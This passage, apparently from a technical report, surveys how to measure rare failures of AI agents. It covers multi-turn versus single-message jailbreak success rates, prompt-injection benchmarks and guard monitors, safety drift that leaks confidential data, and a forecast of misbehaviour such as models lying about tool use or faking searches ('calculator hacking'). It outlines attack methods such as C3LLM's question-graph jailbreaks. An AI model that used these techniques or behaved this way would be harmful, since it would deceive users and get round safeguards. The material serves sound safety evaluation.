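- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop on questions that require combining several facts. Letting the models search for documents improved their answers but didn't remove the drop.

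Li and colleagues limited responses to 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, so their results may understate what the newest models can do in normal use. They also replaced one earlier reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of these conversations, though each had about six replacements, so some conversations would have improved by chance. Most replacements changed nothing, so when earlier replies cause harm, a few seem to cause most of it.

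### The half-life of an agent

Evidence from longer agent tasks seemed at first to support a constant rate. The research organisation METR tests agents on software and research tasks, and measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human time fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve. An agent's chance of completing a task of length t is then

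P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one hour completes 25% of two-hour tasks. The formula also predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a half-life of 59 minutes, that would be 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15.

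Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible formula, the *Weibull curve*, which lets the failure rate change over time:

P(success) = e^(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the time scale. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord to give up the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

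The value of k makes a large difference to any extrapolation. Suppose 1% of the refund agent's five-step trajectories fail, and the Weibull curve holds with time measured in steps:

| k | Failures in 20 steps | Failures in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling rate) | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| 1 (constant rate) | 3.9% | 18% |
| 1.5 (rising rate) | 7.7% | 59% |

METR's curve uses a different formula from the Weibull curve but fits the data about as well. Their predictions differ at very high success rates. According to Ord, the Weibull curve predicts that the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are one-twentieth as long as METR's curve predicts. The data can't show which curve is right at that success rate, let alone at the 99.9% needed by a user who can tolerate only one failure in a thousand.

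### How pooled results can hide a rising rate

The average failure rate per step can fall across a set of tasks even if it doesn't fall within any one task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a constant failure rate of 10% per step, and half are easy, with a constant rate of 1%. At the first step, the average rate is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on hard tasks have failed, so the remaining runs are mainly on easy tasks, and their average rate is 2.2%. Even if the rate in every task doubled over those 20 steps, the average would still fall, to 2.9%.

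Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with falling, constant or rising failure rates within the tasks. The same is true of METR's curve when its slope is gentle enough. So Hamilton's fits don't show that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes within them. If two runs of a task usually both succeed or both fail, tasks of that length must differ a lot in difficulty. In one release of METR's data, this method pointed to a rate that rises within a task for each of the five strongest models. In a newer release it did so for nine of ten models, but for none when Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured with people rather than estimated. The method also assumes that the start of a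 long task is as hard as a complete short task, and the experiment with chains of calculations shows that this can be false. METR's data therefore leave open whether the rate rises or falls within a task.

Human time is also an imperfect substitute for the number of steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increased as human task time rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but increased steadily outside that range. An agent's failure rate per human minute could therefore change with task length even if its failure rate per step did not.

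Self-conditioning and a roughly constant half-life can both be real, partly because they concern different events. The running-sum experiment counts every wrong answer, while METR counts only tasks that the agent fails to complete. A coding agent can run its program, see an error and fix it. Suppose it makes mistakes in 5% of its early steps and corrects 98% of those mistakes, leaving a lasting error in 0.1% of steps. If it later makes mistakes twice as often but corrects 99% of them, the rate of lasting errors is still 0.1%. An agent can't correct a refund that has already reached the customer's bank, so METR's results are a poor guide to failures like that.

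### Measuring the rate for the refund agent

The shop could adapt Zhao's comparison to its own agent. It would prepare pairs of cases with the same first ten steps, where one case ends there and the other needs ten more. It would then run each case many times, with the agent writing its own side of the history. If the agent makes more mistakes by step 10 in the longer cases, the short cases underestimate the error rate for longer ones.

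Forbidden payments may be too rare to compare in this way, but the shop could count more common mistakes, such as misread orders. It could then insert such a mistake into some histories, leave otherwise identical ones unchanged, and measure how much more often a forbidden payment follows. The difference might well be small for a recent reasoning model, as it was for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on competition problems. The shop would still have to test for it, because those models could check a failed solution against the problem they were given. If an agent records the wrong order number, the rest of the conversation might not contain anything that contradicts it.

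## The same systems judged step by step and as a whole

Scoring the same system both step by step and over a whole conversation or run shows directly how far the two scores differ. Experiments that edit or pad a history show that the history can matter, but they don't measure this difference. For chatbots, the comparison is usually between the attack success rate of single messages and that of whole conversations. Agents raise a further problem, because a run can do harm even though each of its actions looks acceptable.

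### One message or several

One such comparison comes from Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies. Each model received 2,006 single hostile prompts and an average of 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Depending on the model, 2.19% to 64.91% of the single prompts succeeded, compared with 7.89% to 88.30% of the multi-turn attacks. These are some of the results:

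| Model | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The two tests rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally safe against single messages, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often over several turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was the fourth most vulnerable model in the first test and the least vulnerable in the second. For eight of the 15 models, the two failure rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. The multi-turn rate was higher for five of these and lower for the other three, which were all Nova models.

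The Nova results suggest that the tests differ in more than length. Cisco's researchers chose the single prompts partly for their high success rates, and Conley and Chang don't report matching the harmful requests across the two sets. Some of each gap could therefore come from differences in what the attacker asked for.

Small differences in the multi-turn ranking also mean little. Six models had rates between 11% and 14%, each with a statistical margin of about plus or minus three points. That margin may be too narrow, because it assumes that all the attacks were independent, although each conversation contained about five.

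*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared multi-turn conversations with single-message attacks that had the same harmful aims. Its benchmark contains 10,389 conversations, each with two to six scripted user messages, to which the tested model writes its own replies. A separate program wrote the single-message attacks. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

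That figure probably overstates the effect of extra turns. The benchmark included only conversations that had already worked on some models, and the single messages came from a different generator. Picking the categories where single messages did worst also makes a large gap more likely, because some of those low scores will be due to chance.

The success rates depend heavily on the judge. For one small DeepSeek model, one automated judge counted 83% of the benchmark's attacks as successful and another counted 27%. When people reviewed a sample of that model's responses, they agreed with the second judge only 13% of the time. They agreed with the first much more often, but it labelled 60% of the harmless responses as harmful.

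### Several turns are also several attempts

An attacker who sends five messages in a conversation may get five chances to succeed, while a single-message test allows only one. By the product rule, if each attempt works independently with probability p, at least one of N works with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose each of Cisco's multi-turn attacks gave the attacker five chances. With five independent single messages, at least one would succeed against Claude Opus 4.5 in 10.5% of cases, close to the 11.2% that Cisco measured for multi-turn attacks. The same calculation gives 87.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, where Cisco measured 88.3%. For GPT-5.4 it gives 13.0%, which accounts for only about half of the increase from single-turn to multi-turn attacks. Repeated attempts could therefore explain nearly all of the increase for some models, but not for all.

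The formula overstates the effect of repetition because some requests fail every time. In *MultiBreak*, under the second judge, 27% of conversations succeeded against the small DeepSeek model in one trial, and 78% succeeded in at least one of ten trials. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 95%. Ten attempts still nearly tripled the success rate without adding turns to any conversation.

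Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, studied how much the number of attempts affects published success rates. They ran five multi-turn attack methods on 159 harmful requests, first with each method's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then gave every method the same limits, with ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no starting again after a failure. Finally, they kept those limits and counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

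| Attack method | Original settings | Equal limits | Equal limits, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

The two methods that looked strongest at first came third and last under the strictest conditions. Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn methods only with one another, so their results don't show how much of the advantage over single messages would remain. But they found that changing either the budget or the judge can shift a success rate by tens of points, as much as most of the gaps in Cisco's report.

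### Whether the attack needs its earlier turns

If an attack depends on the conversation leading up to it, it should stop working without that conversation. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested this with 537 conversations in which people had obtained harmful output from a model. They put each conversation's user messages into one prompt, without the model's replies, and tried three prompt formats on four models that are now old.

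The single prompt succeeded more often than the original conversation in six of the twelve combinations of format and model, and less often in the other six. Its success rate ranged from 7.8 points below the conversation's to 14.3 points above it. The paper's headline success rates of 70.6% to 95.9% are higher because they take the best of the three formats for each conversation, which gives the single prompt three attempts. The single prompts produced fewer responses with the maximum harm score in ten of the twelve combinations. Even so, most of the attacks still worked when compressed into a single prompt, so they can't have depended much on the model's own earlier replies.

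Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed messages from the start of successful attacks, then sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation where the model generated new replies. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get an equally harmful result. In more than half of the successful two-message attacks, the last message alone was enough.

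A single-message test that included that last message would have found the same failure. But that message is hard to find, and both studies started from attacks that had already succeeded in a conversation. As Wei and colleagues point out, the attacker may have needed the earlier turns to work out what to ask later. In that case, the conversation helps the attacker search for a weakness but does little to create it.

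Earlier turns can even hinder an attack. Wei and colleagues took attacks that had failed after five turns and gave each five more. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, continuing the same conversation raised the success rate from 13.8% to 22.0%, while restarting from the most promising point, with only the messages needed to reach it, raised it to 33.9%. A tester who only made conversations longer would have underestimated this model's vulnerability.

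An average can also hide where the extra risk comes from. *APort Vault* (2026) tested a payment agent, so it is especially relevant to the refund agent. In the tests at intermediate difficulty, 10 of 38,204 single-turn attempts and 130 of 36,436 multi-turn attempts got the model to carry out the transaction. The multi-turn rate was nearly 14 times as high, but 112 of the 130 successes came from one category of attack. Without that category, the multi-turn rate was about twice as high, based on only 9 single-turn and 18 multi-turn successes. The shop could learn more from the results for each category than from one overall ratio.

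### What a fair comparison would hold equal

To isolate the effect of the conversation, both tests should use the same harmful requests, attacker, judge and number of messages to the model. They should also choose attacks the same way, so that neither test starts with attacks that have already succeeded.

Results also depend on which turns are scored. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) scores only the last turn, because counting a success at any turn gives one attack several chances. According to the paper, a tester who counts every turn should compare the result with a single-turn attacker who gets as many attempts as there are turns. Scoring only the last turn would not suit the shop, because a forbidden payment at turn three is a failure whatever happens at turn ten. The shop could instead count every turn and allow the single-turn attacker ten attempts.

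*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close to such a comparison. It limits multi-turn attacks to five turns and gives the single-turn methods roughly as many calls to the model. In one of these methods, the attacker reads each response and uses it to improve the next prompt, as a multi-turn attacker can. But the model sees each prompt without the earlier ones, whereas in a multi-turn attack it sees the conversation so far.

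The shop could run this test with an automated hostile customer that sends ten messages, either in a single conversation or in ten new ones, and keeps a record of every reply. The conversation history probably adds little to the risk if both versions lead to forbidden payments equally often, and a lot if the single conversation leads to many more.

Whether attackers succeed through persistence or through the build-up of a conversation affects how the shop should fix the problem, but the risk remains either way. Conley and Chang argue for multi-turn tests mainly because real attackers keep trying. If customers can open as many conversations as they like, a success rate of 2.7% per message offers little protection. The shop would need to know how likely a customer is to succeed within the number of attempts it allows.

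### Harm made of acceptable steps

An agent's task may require it to read a confidential file and later email a summary to someone outside the company. Each action could be fine by itself, but together they may leak confidential data. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this *safety drift*, and in their SafetyDrift study they tried to predict it using risk states.

They gave an agent 40 tasks in a simulated workplace and ran each task five to ten times. A run counted as a violation once the agent had accessed sensitive data, had used a network tool such as email and took an action that it couldn't undo. The rates differed enormously between types of task:

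| Type of task | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 |
| System administration | 4 of 90 |
| Fixing code | 2 of 67 |

Dhodapkar and Pishori then compared several ways of monitoring the agent on 72 runs they had set aside. One was a language model that judged each action on its own. Another judge also saw the three most recent actions. Their own monitor tracked the agent's risk state and used the type of task to estimate the chance of a violation in the next few steps.

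| Monitor | Violating runs caught (of 38) | Safe runs flagged (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of single actions | 20 | 13 |
| Judge that also saw three recent actions | 22 | 16 |
| Running record and type of task | 36 | 4 |

The running record seems to make a huge difference, but the comparison favours it because the monitor used the same rules that decided which runs counted as violations. Those rules also ignored the content of emails, so they counted a violation even when an agent removed every confidential detail from a summary before sending it, and a judge that approved such an email might have been right.

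The type of task could also explain most of the monitor's success. Across all 357 runs, a monitor that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every communication and data-handling run would have caught 180 of the 186 violations and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs. Those rates, 97% and 12%, are about the same as those of Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor. The experiment therefore illustrates how acceptable steps can add up to a violation, but it is weak evidence that a running record detects violations better than simpler methods.

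### What a check on single steps has to remember

Dhodapkar and Pishori argue that checking each step separately can't detect safety drift, which is true if the check has no memory of earlier steps. But their own definition of a violation can be applied one step at a time, using only the running record and the latest action. Once the record shows that the agent has read sensitive data, sending the email is no longer acceptable.

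Research on computer security explains when this works. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies exactly which rules a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. According to a summary by Basin and colleagues (2012), these rules are all *safety properties*. A run's sequence of actions must be enough to show whether it complies, and nothing bad may happen in any opening part of a compliant run. A run that breaks the rule therefore does so at a particular step, and no later action can undo the violation. Such rules can grant or deny access according to what a program did earlier.

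Schneider describes the monitor as an automaton, a simple machine that moves between states. Let m be its memory, a the action the agent proposes and o the result of that action. At each step, the monitor does two things:

1. It allows action aₜ only if the rule permits that action with memory mₜ₋₁.
2. After the action, it updates the memory to mₜ = u(mₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ), where u is a fixed update rule.

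For the confidential file, the memory can be a single flag. It starts at "no" and changes to "yes" when the agent reads confidential data, and the monitor blocks outside emails while the flag is "yes". The flag has only two possible values, however long the run is. With the refund agent's 8 tools, a tester would have to check only 16 combinations of flag value and tool, compared with about 10³² sequences of 20 calls and results. The monitor still has to check every email before it is sent, and someone has to label the confidential files correctly.

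Some rules don't fit this pattern. "Every valid refund is eventually paid" is never broken at any particular step, because the agent could always pay later. The shop can make this rule enforceable by setting a deadline, such as step 20. "The customer's name must not affect the refund" is harder to test, because no single run can show whether the agent would have treated someone else differently. The shop would have to compare runs that differ only in the name.

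### A running total for the refund agent

Suppose a customer paid 60 for an order at a shop where refunds and store credit together must not exceed the price. The agent refunds 40 at step 6 because an item arrived damaged, then issues 30 in store credit at step 14 because the parcel was late. Both amounts pass a check that compares each one separately with the price, but the customer receives 70 in total.

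The monitor can prevent this by remembering the total r already granted for the order. It allows a new amount x only if

r + x ≤ 60

and then adds x to r. The first payment raises r from 0 to 40. The second would raise it to 70, so the monitor blocks it. The total has to remain on record after the conversation ends, or the customer could simply return the next day.

A step-level test can find the same failure. The tester writes a history in which the agent has already refunded 40, lets the model choose its next action, and adds up both amounts when scoring that action.

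This approach works only for harms that the tester has thought of. Suppose a customer asks about a parcel addressed to someone else. In one reply the agent confirms the town, in a later one the street, and in another that nobody was at home at noon. The agent may give details like these to customers every day, but from all three a stranger can learn where a person lives and when the house was empty. The running total of payments would not reveal this. The shop could also record which personal details the agent has revealed about each person, but it would first have to realise that such details can be dangerous in combination.

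Even when the tester knows which harm to look for, the monitor may record too little to identify it. A monitor that records only whether the agent has read another customer's data would block every later email, including those that contain none of that data. To block only the emails that leak the data, the monitor would have to inspect their text, and a simple search can miss a confidential detail that the agent has reworded.

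### Judges that see the whole history

A tester can give a language model the complete history, rather than choosing what to keep, and let the model determine what matters. *TS-Bench*, the benchmark that Mou and colleagues introduced in *ToolSafe*, measures how well this works. Its evaluation set contains 7,188 steps from recorded agent runs. For each step, the model is given the user's request, the available tools, all earlier actions and results, and the action the agent proposes. Before the agent carries out that action, the model has to judge whether it is safe.

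A model that sees an agent's full history can still misjudge its steps. On 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, GPT-4o flagged all 352 unsafe actions. But its accuracy was only 56%, so it must also have flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones. Mou and colleagues found that hidden instructions anywhere in the history made many judge models more likely to flag harmless actions. On another set of steps, GPT-4o missed about 40% of the unsafe actions.

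TS-Guard, a smaller judge trained for this task, caught 89% of the unsafe actions in the AgentDojo steps and wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. All the judges received the history, so these results don't show how much the history helped.

Mou and colleagues also tested the judges as guards during whole runs, with GPT-4o as the agent. Without a guard, attackers achieved their goal in 56% of the AgentDojo tests, and the agent completed 27% of user tasks. TS-Guard cut the attackers' success to about 1%, whether it stopped the run or explained its objection and let the agent continue. The agent completed 21% of user tasks when TS-Guard stopped the run, but 43% when the agent could read the objection and continue. The judge's accuracy on recorded steps could not have shown this difference, because the difference depends on what the agent does after a warning.

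Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, measured how much a tester misses by scoring only the outcome of a run. They gave five models harmful tasks from three benchmarks and scored each run on whether any action broke a safety rule and on whether the agent completed the harmful task. With nothing added to the agents, the share of runs that broke a rule was on average 17.8 percentage points higher than the share that completed the task.

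They also gave the agents *skills*, written instructions for ordinary procedures such as uploading a file. On the same harmful requests, adding skills turned 50 of 151 safe runs unsafe. In 24 of those 50, the agent broke a rule without completing the harmful task.

Finally, they added a guard that reviewed each proposed action together with the request and the history. If it objected, the run ended. The effect on an agent with skills depended on the score:

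| Benchmark | Harm completed, without and with the guard | Any rule broken, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| LPS-Bench | 55.4% → 3.1% | 66.2% → 20.0% |
| SafeAgentBench | 52.7% → 28.7% | 86.7% → 44.0% |
| AgentHarm | 13.9% → 2.0% | 30.7% → 6.9% |

On LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long computer tasks, the guard almost eliminated completed harm, but one run in five still contained a rule-breaking action that the guard had approved. The guard could approve one bad action and still prevent the full harm by stopping the run at a later step. The refund agent's guard might not be able to do this, because a single forbidden payment completes the harm.

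## Estimating failure rates from sampled and recorded conversations

A guard can reduce the number of forbidden payments, but the shop still needs to know how many remain. It can estimate this from a random sample of trajectories, with an error that depends on the size of the sample, not on the total number of trajectories. The estimate applies only to the kind of conversation sampled, so the sample's source matters as much as its size.

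### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent handles 3,000 independent 20-step trajectories, with customers like the shop's real ones, and makes no forbidden payment. If 0.1% of all such trajectories failed, a clean result would have a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of trajectories fail. For n clean runs, the upper limit is roughly

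3/n

This is the *rule of three*. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, because 5% is one in 20.

The result just meets the shop's target of one failure in a thousand. With any failures in the sample, the shop needs more runs to support the same claim:

| Trajectories with a forbidden payment | Runs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The shop has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it keeps adding runs until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer applies. If it repairs the agent after a failure, it needs a new sample, because the repaired agent is a different system.

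The 3,000 runs also contain 60,000 clean steps. By the rule of three, at most one step in 20,000 fails. The product rule converts this back to a failure rate of at most 0.1% for 20-step runs, and gives at most about 1% for 200-step runs. The 1% figure holds only if the per-step failure rate does not rise, and it did rise in some of the experiments on earlier mistakes.

The failure rate could even have risen by step 20 without the shop noticing, because only 3,000 of the 60,000 steps are examples of step 20. An agent that never fails in its first 19 steps and then fails 0.1% of the time at every step from the 20th on would have a 5% chance of passing the shop's test, yet about 17% of its 200-step trajectories would contain a forbidden payment. The shop would need to run some 200-step trajectories to support a claim about them.

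### Rare responses to the same message

Each run draws a customer at random, and the model draws its words at random. One run per customer is enough to estimate an average over all customers, but it gives little information about a customer who sends the same message thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it drew 10,000 random responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

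Angell and colleagues measure such rare responses with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from this altered version, and give each harmful response x the weight

p(x)/q(x)

where p(x) is its probability under the real model and q(x) its probability under the altered one. The average weight, counting harmless responses as zero, estimates the real model's rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

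The method needs access to the model's internals, which many companies that rent a model don't have. It would also be harder to use on whole trajectories, because each run's weight is a product over every token the agent writes, and a few runs with enormous weights could dominate the estimate.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead search through the possible responses to one prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The total is a proven lower limit on the true probability of harm. A lower limit can show that a model is too dangerous to use, but the shop needs an upper limit to show that its agent is safe enough.

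### Sampling hostile conversations

Wang and colleagues, who pointed out that a fixed benchmark covers few of the possible attack sequences, use random sampling in a method they call C3LLM. They started with 68 harmful aims, such as learning how to make a toxin. For each aim, language models wrote related but less harmful questions, many of them about a relevant person or book. If the aim was to build a bomb, one question might be about Alfred Nobel's main contribution to history. Wang and colleagues kept 100 questions per aim.

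They arrange the questions in a *query graph*. A program scores how similar two questions are in meaning, and links them if the score is between 0.4 and 0.8, so linked questions are related without being near copies. A conversation consists of five different questions, which Wang and colleagues draw in one of four ways:

- at random from all the questions, with a jailbreak text added to about one in five
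- along the links of the graph, so that each question leads naturally to the next
- along the links, with a last question that must be close to the harmful aim
- adaptively, where a question closer to the aim is more likely after the model answers, and a more distant one is more likely after it refuses

They ran 50 conversations for each aim and each way of drawing, and GPT-4o judged whether any reply gave away the forbidden information. They then calculated a 95% *Clopper-Pearson interval* for the failure rate. If x of the 50 conversations fail, the lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would have that probability. With no failures in n conversations, the upper limit is

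1 − 0.025^(1/n)

If none of 50 sampled conversations fails, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the failure rate has an upper limit of 7.1%. The rule of three gives 6% because it puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end.

These are the median limits for the 40 aims related to cybercrime:

| Model | Random, with jailbreaks | Linked, ending near the aim | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
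| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |

The lower limit for DeepSeek-R1 is above 70%, which is alarming, although all four models are now old. The table also shows how much the result depends on the sampling method. Random questions with jailbreaks were the most effective of the three methods against DeepSeek-R1 but the least effective against gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4. Each guarantee applies only to the distribution that was sampled, and none of these distributions describes how people use the models.

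Wang and colleagues say an interval of 40 to 60% would mean that at least 40% of the possible sequences can produce a catastrophic response. That follows if all sequences are equally likely. But the adaptive method is more likely to choose some sequences than others, so a much smaller share of them could account for 40% of the probability.

Fifty conversations are also too few for the shop's purposes. Even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be 7%, and the shop would need 60 times as many conversations to lower that figure to 0.1%. The 95% confidence applies to each interval separately, so of the 272 intervals C3LLM produces per model, up to about 14 could be expected not to contain the true rate.

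C3LLM gives some evidence on how single messages compare with conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4 and cybercrime, it covered 160 combinations of aim and sampling method. The lower limit exceeded the success rate of single questions by more than five percentage points in 95 of them, but exceeded the success rate of fixed five-question conversations by that much in only 16. So for this model, fixed conversations would also have revealed most of what the single questions missed. The conversations had five chances to succeed, so the earlier warning about repeated attempts applies here too. In a smaller experiment with one aim, longer conversations generally raised the limits for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, but changed little for gpt-oss-120b.

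### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A company that already has a model in use can sample from its own records instead of inventing conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI under the name Deployment Simulation. It works as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep everything up to and including each message, and discard the rest.
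2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a language model to grade each response for known kinds, and take the share of bad responses as the forecast for the new model.
5. If the company releases the new model, grade its real responses in the same way and compare.

This is a step-level test with off-policy prefixes, but unlike in most such tests, its prefixes occur in roughly the same proportions as in real use.

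Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content, hate and false claims of having used a tool.

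### How good the forecasts were

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. Williams and colleagues compared their method, Deployment Simulation, with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously caused problems. When the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

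Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without the extremism cases, Deployment Simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7. With smaller changes included, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27. Deployment Simulation still looks better, but its lead is smaller than in the headline figures.

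Error rates on difficult prompts are poor forecasts of failure rates in ordinary use, since testers choose those prompts for another purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that these error rates don't represent average use.

The forecasts of actual rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the truth. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger. Here are four of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 turns:

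| Misbehaviour | Old model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for its rate was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming no change would have been much closer. The forecast for lying about tools was almost exactly right, even though that rate had more than tripled.

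Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses before looking at GPT-5.4's real results. The first was that Deployment Simulation would be more accurate than assuming the old model's rates still held. The data did not support this. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. One reason is that many rates barely changed. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation did better in eight.

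The second hypothesis was that it would be more accurate than a forecast based on Challenging Prompts. It was more accurate in six of nine categories and on average (p = 0.047). However, the researchers had corrected an error in the other method after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this result as confirmation.

The results were consistent with the third hypothesis, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about one turn in 35,000. Williams and colleagues set the threshold this high because they assumed that their search could reliably find only behaviours that appeared at least ten times. A failure with a rate of one in 230,000 would probably appear at least once in the sample of about 700,000 conversations, but the search could miss it.

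### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the old model's conversations differ from the new model's, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own conversations after its release. The simulated environment accounts for any difference between the rewritten responses and the originals, and the conversation prefixes account for any difference between GPT-5.4's results on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own.

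The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the software in real use, and say they have since fixed this.

This is encouraging for testing with recorded conversations. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, so the older model's replies may have looked much like the newer model's. The prefixes also came from different weeks and users, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of which model wrote the replies. An error of 2.5 times would still matter to the shop, because a failure rate estimated at 0.1% could really be 0.25%.

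### From a rate per turn to a rate per conversation

Deployment Simulation gives a rate per turn, while a user who has a long conversation may care about the chance of at least one failure. If calculator hacking occurs in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns, and each turn of a 50-turn conversation fails independently at that rate, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.000352)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.7%

The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 would have given less than 0.1%, so the 21-fold error carries over almost unchanged.

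The assumption of independence is doubtful because some users ask for many calculations and others for none, so failures probably cluster in certain conversations. If every turn of an affected conversation failed, only 0.035% of conversations would be affected. The union bound, which doesn't require independence, gives an upper limit of 1.76%. But that limit assumes that turns in 50-turn conversations fail as often as the average turn in the sample, which includes conversations of all lengths.

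Williams and colleagues say, without giving figures, that simulating more than one turn did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This is plausible for an average rate per turn, which is what they wanted to estimate. Errors from the environment could also have hidden a small improvement. The finding doesn't mean that simulating single turns is enough to tell whether failures cluster within a conversation or lead to one another.

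### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent is harder to replay because its actions depend on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites, which often can't be reconstructed exactly. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model four aids:

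- the original run, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

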